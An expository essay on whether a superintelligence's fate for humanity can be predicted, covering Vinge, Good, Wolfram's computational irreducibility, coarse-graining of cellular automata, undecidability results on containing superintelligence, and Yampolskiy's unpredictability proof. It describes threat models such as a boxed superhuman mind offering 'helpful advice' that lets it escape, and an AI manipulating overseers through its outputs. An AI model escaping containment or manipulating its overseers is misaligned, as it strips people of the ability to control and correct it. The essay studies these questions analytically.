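# Predicting whether an AI far more capable than human civilisation would coexist with humanity or destroy it

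## What is being asked, and what would count as a prediction

A superintelligence is an AI, or a society of AIs, that far exceeds the combined ability of human civilisation in nearly every domain. None exists, but mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least 1959 about what one would do with the people who built it. A good part of that argument is about whether anyone could work out the answer in advance.

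Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the doubt its best-known form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would produce minds greater than human within thirty years, through computers, large networks, very close links between people and machines, or improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, meaning a point past which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He saw a symptom of this among writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

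Why should better minds produce a wall, and not just faster change? Vinge leaned here on the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. The machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. People design only the first machine in this chain. Good asked who he was to guess what principles the later designers would devise. (He then guessed anyway, a little: humanity would probably build the thing in its own image.)

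In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Six years later, he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought Good had not followed the idea to its worst consequence, because such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge counted physical extinction among the possibilities, but he also sketched a golden age with something close to immortality. Both are fairly detailed pictures of a future he had described as hidden behind an opaque wall.

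### Capability, power and goals

Good compared his machine with individual people. A superintelligence has to outdo all people together, with their institutions, libraries and factories, which is much harder than outdoing each person individually. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind run very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight, and he took strong superhumanity as the better guide to what would come, though it is harder to picture.

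Capability is how well a system achieves whatever goals it has, across many kinds of task. Power over humanity is the ability to decide what happens to people whether or not they agree. An observer cannot tell what a system's goals are from either its capability or its power, though people arguing about AI often assume otherwise.

Suppose a novice plays a chess master at a club. The master is far more capable at chess, but if the novice holds the only key to the building, she decides when play stops, however well he plays. Now suppose the master holds both the key and the lease. He can put her out whenever he likes, and could do so just as easily if he played badly. Whether he does depends on what he wants. Even with the same skill and control, the evening will go differently if he wants to win than if the novice is his daughter and he wants a close game that brings her back next week.

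Vinge expected the gap between capability and power to close quickly for a superhuman mind. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally let the prisoner out. The thought experiment is about power, and it takes for granted that the prisoner's goal is to leave.

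Coexistence means that humanity survives alongside the superintelligence, on terms that may be good or poor. Vinge remarked that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and pointed to the different ways people treat animals. A family dog, a battery hen and a sparrow in a city park all coexist with humans. A forecast of coexistence is therefore only a forecast of survival, and whether the survivors would be glad to have survived is a separate question.

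### Actions, outcomes and probabilities

The novice can make more than one sort of forecast about her game, and the debate over superintelligence regularly mixes them up.

She can try to predict the master's next move. This is action prediction, and she will mostly fail at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that a person would have to be at least as good at chess as the program Stockfish 17 to predict its moves (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) observes that a weak player trying to predict what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will do can only guess at the best move on the board. The same player would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster, so believing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change which moves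 the player predicts.

Outcome prediction is saying what state of affairs a system's steps will lead to, without knowing the steps. A weak chess player facing Kasparov expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov. The class of such positions is enormous and vague, but the forecast has content because a vast number of other final positions would refute it. Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving. That confidence requires him to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the roads.

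A spectator can predict that a chess master will beat a weaker player because the rules define winning, the master is presumably trying to win, and play is confined to sixty-four squares. If the master might be letting his daughter win, even a spectator who is certain of his skill cannot predict the result. With a superintelligence, the goal is uncertain and nobody can define the limits of what it could do. Much of the dispute is about how far people can reduce these two uncertainties beforehand.

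The novice can also give a probability, and say that the master would win ninety-nine games in a hundred. That forecast may be good even if she wins tonight. Testing it takes many games, or a record of similar ones, which is what chess ratings are based on. No such record exists for superintelligences. Probability and outcome prediction overlap, since for Yudkowsky the degree to which one thinks Kasparov the better player is simply the probability one gives to his winning. But a person can give a one-in-ten chance of disaster without claiming to know what will happen, and another can argue that some goals lead to disaster without saying how likely anyone is to build a system that has them.

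Confusing predicting the moves with predicting the outcome leads to two bad inferences. The first is that because nobody could predict the moves, nobody could know how the game ends. The novice is a counterexample, since he can't predict the moves but can predict that he will lose. The second is that because the end of a chess game is foreseeable, the end of a contest with a superintelligence is too. This assumes, without saying so, that the contest also has a known goal and a known board. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at least avoids the first mistake. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims only that specific actions can't be predicted precisely and consistently, and he allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

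### Early replies to Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked a panel of critics to comment on Vinge's idea and gathered their comments in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). The exchange then moved to a public mailing list for two weeks. Vinge answered thirteen commentators. He was used to hearing people doubt that machines could equal human minds at all, but this group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

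Michael Nielsen, a physicist, proposed reading "unknowable" as "unpredictable" and then asked what makes something predictable. A prediction doesn't have to be certain; before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability that he would. On this reading, a future is wholly unpredictable if every possibility deserves the same probability, and Nielsen found it ridiculous to say that of a world with dominant AI. He argued that people can at least rule out some possibilities, beginning with those that physical law excludes, such as signalling faster than light or a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists showed in 1982 that the copying device is impossible, using only facts known since the 1920s, so people can learn more about the limits on future technology without knowing what the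 technology will be.

The novice knows some of the rules that the master has to obey. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could reach. But these limits do little to help predict the fate of humanity, because the laws of physics allow a superintelligence either to kill everyone or to leave everyone alone. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably not the interesting ones, and was unsure how much anyone could say about politics or economic life.

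The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to predict the outcome from a superintelligence's goals. In his comment, much of which Yampolskiy reprints, he reasoned that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values, so those values would determine what the world looked like. People would build or become the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Bostrom therefore suggested listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, working out which state of the world would maximise each one, and predicting that the world will end up in one of those states. He added two forecasts that depend much less on anyone's values. Space colonisation would spread outwards at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and, if several independent agents were competing, their behaviour would follow economic rationality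 in some respects.

Bostrom's argument could predict more than Nielsen's, since the builders' values might well include the survival of people. But it is less secure, because it works only if the system ends up with the values its builders intended. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a mind with some other purpose, such as turning the matter of the universe into park benches, but he treated such a mistake as the exception. If it is closer to the rule, the short list of plausible values becomes very long, and the method no longer rules out much. He also admitted that even if the value were known, it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter would maximise it.

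He also had a practical objection to the wall. If nothing about the far side can be known, nobody has a reason to steer towards a better version of it, because no present act connects to any later consequence. But Vinge had urged people to steer, comparing the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, while granting that the right action might not be clear.

Vinge partly retreated, restating his claim as the milder one that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He kept the strong version as an intuition but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. Nielsen had also suggested that superhuman minds might relate to people roughly as people relate to bacteria, which live on in their own niches. Vinge replied that coexistence seemed plausible, perhaps because the two would want different real estate,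 though he worried about second- and third-rate superhumans left behind in ours. In a post on the timing of the singularity, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge's restated claim therefore allows some prediction, and people have argued since about how much.

### The question in late 2026

As of October 2026, AI systems outperform the best humans in some fields, including chess and others beyond board games, but not in all. No system or collection of systems exceeds human civilisation as a whole or holds power over humanity. Vinge's window runs until 2030. Nobody can test the question directly because there is no superintelligence to observe, and if one destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. People have to argue from theory, from past contests between unequal parties, and from the behaviour of much weaker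 AI systems.

They have reached four positions from that material. Some hold that nobody can calculate the outcome in advance because the process is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding its result is much shorter than letting it run. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome is foreseeable and fatal. They rely on what Yudkowsky's circle calls Vingean uncertainty, which is being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of where its actions lead. Others think coexistence can be expected. A fourth group thinks the long-run effects of AI are so uncertain that no specific scenario deserves much credence and nobody can give a useful probability for any of them.

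## The case that the outcome can only be found by letting it happen

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has made the most detailed case that nobody can calculate the outcome beforehand. His argument starts with programs so simple that a child could carry them out on squared paper. He claims that even someone who knows every rule of such a program often can't find out what it will do without running it. If that is true of programs this simple, there seems little hope of calculating what a society of powerful AIs would do.

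### Rule 30

In 1981 Wolfram had a computer run every rule of one simple type. He recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?* that he had assumed simple rules would produce simple behaviour, and never imagined that these rules would include something like Rule 30.

The rules belong to elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. At every step each cell takes a new colour, which depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight combinations of colours, and a rule has to give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 is:

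new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from a single black cell in an endless white row, the first steps are:

```
step 0:          1
step 1:         111
step 2:        11001
step 3:       1101111
step 4:      110010001
```

Anyone can check these by hand. The middle cell at step 2 has three black cells above it, and 1 XOR (1 OR 1) is 0. After a few hundred steps, much of the triangle looks like noise, although nothing random has gone into it. The column starting at the first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the obvious way to find its millionth entry is to work out a million rows.

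The left edge, by contrast, is predictable. The cell just outside it is white, with a white cell on its left and the black edge cell on its right, so its new colour is 0 XOR (0 OR 1), which is 1, or black. This happens at every step, so we know the leftmost cell of row one trillion is black without computing the row. Similar algebra shows that the second cell from the left is always black once it appears, the third is white from step 2 onwards, and the fourth alternates between white and black. But working inwards one column at a time never reaches the middle of the row, because the middle moves one cell further from the edge at each step.

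Wolfram calls features like the black edge "pockets of computational reducibility". He thinks every irreducible system has infinitely many of them, so he accepts that some things about such a system can be predicted.

### Why an observer can't get ahead

Wolfram expects computational irreducibility, the lack of any real shortcut to a process's result, to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations, whether they consist of brain tissue, electronics or moving air. An observer predicting a system also has to compute the answer, with a brain, mathematics or a machine. If the principle is right, the observer's computation is no more sophisticated than the system's own, so the observer has no general way to reach the result sooner. Wolfram writes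 that people would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system to do that.

He has tried to find shortcuts with machine learning. In one experiment he trained a neural network of about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's history, then showed it the first half of a history and had it predict the second. It mostly got the simple parts right. In the complicated parts it was often only roughly right, and small errors made everything after them worse. He would expect this, but one fairly small network failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there isn't one.

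The principle is an unproven hypothesis about the world. Even for the elementary cellular automata, Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most of the complicated rules are irreducible. Rule 30 looks irreducible, but nobody has proved that it is.

In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, a talk for the website Edge, Wolfram (2016) described brains and weather as equivalent computers. Two systems can be equally sophisticated in his sense and still be hugely unequal in capability; a thunderstorm, for example, can't play chess. His principle of computational equivalence therefore doesn't limit how far an AI could outclass people at achieving its aims.

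Irreducibility means that a prediction can't skip steps, but a faster computer can still run those steps sooner. A fast computer can run a million steps of Rule 30 before someone working on squared paper finishes the first hundred, so its owner can predict what that person will find. In principle, people could forecast a superintelligence in the same way, by running a copy of it and of the world around it on a faster machine. But they would then be running a superintelligence, which is very close to letting it happen.

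### A civilisation of AIs

Wolfram applied these ideas to AI in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He granted that ChatGPT itself was probably doing "quite shallow" computation, because data passes through the network once for each piece of text and only that text is fed back in. His argument is about AIs that make fuller use of computation. People could keep an AI simple enough to predict, but it would then lose most of its usefulness. He told Katherine Mangu-Ward of *Reason*, in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), that an AI that does only what people can predict "can't do very much".

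In the essay, Wolfram imagines that people agree on an "AI constitution", a set of principles written as precisely as possible, and that AIs then use it to run much of the world through self-executing contracts. Nobody could foresee all the consequences of such a constitution. Human legal systems deal with surprises by adding patches, such as new laws and precedents. Wolfram sees no room for patches if AIs run everything on their own, because an AI following its constitution has no way to recognise a bad result as a mistake. People also couldn't prove in advance that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic meaning of the word, a difficulty he connects with Alan Turing's halting problem.

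He thinks the result would be a "civilization of the AIs" that people would have to accept and adapt to, as they do with the weather. People could say some things about it, perhaps more in the style of psychology than physics, but it would occasionally produce the equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. He therefore thinks people should try to build their own civilisation so that such surprises don't fundamentally matter to it.

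Wolfram says that AIs will follow their rules as nature does, and that nobody can foresee whether the consequences will be bad for humanity. Nature could wipe humanity out too, but he feels that, apart from accidents from space, the natural world is in enough of an equilibrium that nothing too dramatic will happen. AIs are new, he says, and may be different.

The essay also predicts that people will coexist with the AIs as they do with nature, but the comparison doesn't support this very well. Wolfram himself points out that humans and their ancestors have been adapting to nature for billions of years, and have evolved senses and habits of mind that exploit its predictable parts. They have had no such time with AIs. The comparison is also biased toward survival, because only a species that nature hasn't yet wiped out can make it.

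### Why Wolfram expects no single winner

Wolfram does argue for one particular outcome, which is that there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner. He is responding to the common worry that AIs will improve themselves until one "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. He argues that no computational system can be best at everything, because whatever achievement anyone names, some possible program exceeds it. For example, given any length of time, there is a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules) that runs for longer than that and then halts.

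The mathematics is fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow. To dominate the Earth, a system has to beat only the rivals that somebody has actually built, even if better programs are possible. It could also use its lead to stop anyone from building them. Nor would it have to be best at everything, since it could hold back more skilled rivals by controlling access to something they need.

Wolfram concedes that the ecosystem, even if it is the final outcome, may not be what happens in the shorter term, and that the current tendency to centralise AI could make its behaviour less stable. He also worries that AIs may pick up a "drive to win" from the people they learn from and perhaps use it against them, and he hopes the AI constitution would restrain them in the meantime. This is a large concession, because a later ecosystem would not protect people if a single system killed everyone before it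 formed.

In the *Reason* interview he gives a more practical reason to expect many AIs. Once ChatGPT had shown what was possible, building something similar was not so difficult, and a number of companies and countries did. He thinks a "society of AIs" is more stable than one AI that rules the rest. His ChatGPT example seems to address what matters, which is how hard it is for rivals to catch up, but the leader's advantage could grow in the future.

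Even a lasting ecosystem might have no place for people. Wolfram says that evolution can never produce an ultimate winning organism, for the same reason that no program is best at everything. If he is right, species can still die out. Most that have ever lived are extinct, and many of them lost out to competitors that were far from being ultimate winners.

Wolfram says nobody can foresee what the AIs will do, yet he predicts that there will be many of them in rough balance. The two claims are consistent, because he allows that irreducible systems have predictable features. But if he can predict that balance without predicting the details, somebody else might be able to predict whether humanity survives in the same way.

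### Prediction after throwing away the detail

The main reply to Wolfram is that forecasters seldom want the details. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. The room holds about 10²⁵ molecules, and the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the people working there can still be sure that the air won't gather in one corner and suffocate them.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on Wolfram's own automata. In their paper of 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for ways of coarse-graining each of the 256 elementary rules, that is, of describing its large-scale features and ignoring the rest. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, chose a way P of turning each block into one coarse cell, and looked for a new rule B that satisfies

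P(A run for N steps) = B(P(starting row), run for one step)

where A is the original rule. The equation has to hold for every possible starting row. It means that a forecaster can throw away the detail at the beginning, run the cheaper rule, and get exactly the coarse picture that the full calculation would have given. For that to work, any two rows that look the same in the coarse description must go on looking the same.

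Rule 146 produces patterns that seem random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a steady rate. So we can predict how the solid black stretches of Rule 146 shrink without knowing anything about the irregular pattern around them.

Rule 184 is a toy model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) reduces it to a coarser rule with three kinds of stretch, which are roughly empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The coarser rule tracks the jams but not individual cars.

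They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 is among the 16 they failed to coarse-grain, along with Rules 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these four that swap left with right, black with white, or both.

The 240 successes are also less impressive than the number suggests, since many of those rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse version can be as complicated as the original. The only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible was Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found a predictable coarse version of it, but a trivial one. It records only whether a block shows the pattern 01010, which can appear in Rule 110's starting row but never again, so after the first step the answer is always no. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) applies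 the result to economies and societies, and describes Rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system, which is true only in this trivial sense. Israeli and Goldenfeld had a better example in a 14-colour automaton that is also a universal computer. Its designers had left part of its rule table open, and when the gaps are filled suitably, a coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

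Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed to coarse-grain 16 rules, including Rule 30, only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Their numerical experiments suggested that almost every automaton has some coarse version at a large enough scale, though they couldn't prove it. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a much faster search and checked every possible coarse-graining of one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 rules. They also pointed out that nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any scale.

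The trick that worked on Rule 110 cannot work on Rule 30, however much computing power is available, because no pattern in Rule 30 disappears permanently. Every pattern has a predecessor, and one can construct it by choosing the two rightmost cells of the previous row freely and then solving for the others from right to left, since each left-hand cell equals the new cell XOR (centre OR right). If Rule 30 has a coarse version, it will be more interesting than the one for Rule 110.

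The automaton's left edge stays black when it starts from a single black cell, so some predictions are possible without coarse-graining. A coarse-graining has to work for every starting row, but a forecaster who knows the starting row can make predictions that depend on it.

### Is human survival a large-scale feature?

Wolfram can accept nearly all of this. He already believes in pockets of reducibility, where some feature of a system can be predicted without simulating every step. The weather, which he uses as a comparison, has one, since nobody can say whether it will rain in Boston on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. The question is whether humanity's survival is predictable, like the traffic jam, or unpredictable, like the fate of one particular car.

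Extinction resembles the jam in some ways. It is a coarse event, and many different histories lead to it. If AIs took over most of the planet's land and sunlight for their own purposes, a forecaster could tell that people would be in trouble without knowing the order in which it happened.

But whether AIs would do that could depend on something small, such as one clause in Wolfram's constitution or a quirk in how somebody trained the first system. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition applies here, at least as an analogy. The coarse description "people are alive, and AIs run the infrastructure" covers both a world whose AIs want people to flourish and a world whose AIs don't care about people. The two worlds may look identical in the first year and completely different in the fiftieth, so the description doesn't meet the condition. A workable description would have to include the AIs' aims and,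 if those aims drift as the AIs learn, whatever governs the drift.

Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that can settle into either of two long-run patterns. A good coarse description shows which pattern a given starting point leads to without tracing the path. If the future with AI is like that, with survival as one pattern and extinction as the other, then the outcome is predictable from a start well inside the set of starting points that lead to one pattern, but depends on tiny details near the border between the two sets. Knowing which case applies would take a theory of AIs' aims, which irreducibility doesn't supply. They also found that a system allows only some coarse descriptions, so people can't make survival predictable just by caring about it a great deal.

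Computational irreducibility rules out a general method for calculating everything that AIs will do, and probably any complete guarantee about them. It leaves open whether we can predict if they would coexist with humanity or destroy it. Wolfram says that nobody has yet found the pockets of reducibility in a world run by AIs, meaning the features that can be predicted without working through every step. He says that finding them may take new science and a deliberate choice about how people live alongside the machines.

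### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks he can predict the outcome. He and Wolfram argued about it in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released on 11 November 2024. The episode runs for four hours and eighteen minutes, and they spent a good part of it on consciousness, personal identity and quantum mechanics. A blog post from the next day, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), calls the conversation long and rambling and judges that the two men managed to "find one another" by the fourth hour.

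Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed mainly about goals, not irreducibility. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to predict a superintelligence's moves, so he can accept most of what Wolfram says about them. According to the summary by the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Yudkowsky's case is that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, is difficult, and that an AI may develop goals at odds with human values. Wolfram acknowledged that there could be risks, but he asked what it means to say that a machine wants something, and whether such talk just treats it as a person. By listeners' accounts, he accepted late in the conversation that training could leave an AI with aims nobody had chosen. He didn't share Yudkowsky's view that most such aims, pursued by something very capable, would end with everyone dead, but he said that he could be convinced and would need time to think.

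This fits his earlier views. In the 2016 talk he said that goals come from human biology and history, and that a machine has none of its own. In the 2023 essay he expected a civilisation of AIs to develop its own history, but doubted that people could describe its actions in terms of goals they would recognise. If he is right about that, Yudkowsky's forecast loses its main support, because it is based on what an AI is trying to achieve. People could still be in danger, since something without goals, such as a hurricane, can kill them.

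Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk". In a post about the discussion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, quoted his reason, which is that nobody would call an asteroid heading straight for Earth "asteroid risk" (MIRI, 2025). An asteroid is one of the most reducible things in nature, because astronomers can calculate its path years ahead with a few equations. By comparing AI to an asteroid, Yudkowsky assumes that its outcome can also be calculated in advance, which Wolfram doubts, while Wolfram assumes that it can't when he compares AI to the weather.

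Wolfram doesn't seem to have changed his answer since. His company's website lists the 2023 essay as a forthcoming ebook, dated 2026, with the same chapter titles, including "So Will It End Badly?"

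## Mathematical limits on predicting a more capable system

Wolfram's claim that there are no shortcuts depends on an unproved principle. Other writers have looked for stronger support in proofs. Three of their arguments recur: one from the theory of what computers can't decide, one from the definition of superintelligence, and one from the mathematics of prediction. The theorems are mostly sound, but they imply much less about humanity's future than people often infer.

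### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten finishes. Another program might check each even number from four upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It finishes only if Goldbach's conjecture, an old claim that no such number exists, is false.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that can correctly determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

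To see why, suppose someone had written a halting test, H. She could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to test whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If H returns yes, D runs forever, and if H returns no, D halts. When she runs D on its own text, H predicts what D itself will do, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so it can't be a correct halting test.

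In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, for example whether it accepts exactly one password. A program could first run another computation, T, and then, if T finishes, accept only the password "swordfish". If T runs forever, the program accepts no password. A perfect test for one-password programs would therefore determine whether T halts, which no procedure can do for every T.

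### A general test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the same trick with harm in place of the password. They imagined a test, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans. Then they described this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    then harm humans
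```

T has no contact with the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm reaches its last line only if T halts, so it harms people exactly when T halts. A correct test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* applies this to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine could simulate any other program, would take the state of the world as its input, and could do at least one thing that harms people. It concludes that nobody can write a controller that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. The abstract of the version published in 2021 calls "total containment" impossible in principle.

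The theorem depends heavily on the word "total", which requires the controller to identify both harmful and harmless programs correctly. Safety requires only that it never allow a harmful program to run. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious controller that refuses every program it can't prove harmless. Such a controller would refuse HaltHarm, because the program's text contains an instruction to harm humans. It would also refuse many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

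The theorem also rules out only a test that works for all programs, and humanity will face particular ones. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no general test for whether a program behaves like a calculator, since a program could behave like one only if some other computation halts, and no general test can determine whether a computation halts. People still build reliable calculators. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes a similar argument and says that the paper's result doesn't preclude practical work on making future systems safe.

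Alfonseca and his co-authors expected this reply. They granted that billions of programs run without formal guarantees and that nobody expects a phone app to start a nuclear war. They also granted that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in that way if people wanted to use it against epidemics or poverty.

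Alfonseca and colleagues supported this with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a tiny Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves as many marks as any machine of its size can before halting. The record holder with five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody yet knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would halt. They argued that if machines this small are so hard to judge, a superintelligence must be harder.

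The busy beaver has since become a better example for the other side. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer than the known record holder. The general problem remains undecidable, but people used a variety of methods to determine whether each five-state machine halts. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to predict. A program that adds up a shopping bill has far more than five states, but it is easy to predict because somebody wrote it to be.

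Most people who ask whether AI will destroy humanity have some deadline in mind, and a deadline also changes the mathematical problem. Whether a program will ever harm anyone is undecidable in general, but whether it will do so within its first trillion steps can be decided by running it in isolation for that many steps. For an AI, this would also require simulating the world it acts on, which may take more computation than is feasible. That would be a practical limit, not one that follows from undecidability.

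In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) made a related objection to another of the paper's claims, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is superintelligent. The theorem covers only properties that depend on inputs and outputs, and Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property with a time limit, though Fox notes that such a property can still be undecidable for some other reason.

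### Systems that can run anything, or change themselves

The theorem can still limit prediction when there is only one, unchanging system to judge. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a highly intelligent system could simulate any program, and note that language models with external memory already can. If such a system ran every program it received and then did harm if that program halted, no procedure could sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. They think AI engineers therefore have to show that their systems are not like this, and that nobody yet knows how.

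But people can simulate any program too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. A maths teacher could work through any program by hand, yet her colleagues can be confident that she won't attack anyone when it halts, because nothing about her makes violence depend on the result. A system's ability to carry out arbitrary computations doesn't establish the relevant point, which is whether its harmful actions depend on them.

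A system that rewrites itself is a harder case because a verdict on its current version may not hold for the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the undecidability results to such systems. Every change would require a new certificate, and no general method can guarantee one before the change is made, when it is needed to decide whether to allow the change. If the certificate comes afterwards, the new version is already acting in the meantime. The paper also considers a chain of AIs, each checking the one before it, and finds the same obstacle at every level.

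This is probably the most worrying use of undecidability, because a superintelligence may well arise through many rounds of self-modification. But the result applies only when the changes can be arbitrary. If engineers start with components they have proved safe, and allow only changes they have proved preserve safety, they can produce an endless series of systems with the same guarantee. However, they would need a precise definition of safety for humanity and a way to improve a powerful AI using only the permitted changes. Undecidability doesn't show that this is impossible, but as far as I can tell, the theorems don't show that it is feasible either.

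None of this makes extinction more or less likely. The harm theorem would hold whether every AI ever built was kind to people or the first one killed everyone.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof in Yampolskiy's 2019 paper is much shorter and needs no theory of computation. He wants to show that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

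The proof rules out only predicting every decision a more capable system makes, so its conclusion holds even if people get just one wrong. A novice may correctly predict that a chess master will recapture after losing a queen, and anyone can predict a superintelligence's answer to two plus two. The proof doesn't show which decisions would surprise us, or that any of them would affect whether we survive.

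Being able to predict decisions is also different from being smart. Suppose the novice is watching a chess program play, and has the same program with the same settings on a faster computer at home. She can predict every move before it appears on the board, and could make those moves herself if she were playing, but she still can't play chess without the program.

Yampolskiy could reply that the novice and her computer together are as good at chess as the program, so his proof still holds if we count the pair as the predictor. I think that is right, but then his conclusion is only that people can't predict a superintelligence unaided. The proof doesn't rule out predicting one by running a copy of it.

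The practical objections to predicting a system by running a copy of it are more serious than the logical one. A copy predicts the original only if it gets the same inputs, which is easy to arrange in chess but extremely hard in a world full of people and other AIs. In an interview recorded on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that people can't contain a superintelligence for long if they look at its outputs, because it could use those outputs to manipulate them. If he is right, running the copy may be as dangerous as running the original.

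Yampolskiy makes fairly modest claims about outcomes in the 2019 paper. He concedes that statistical prediction can beat chance, and he notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win. He goes further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a magazine article written with Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023). They repeat the argument about specific actions and add that people have no way of knowing what a superintelligence's activities would mean for human survival.

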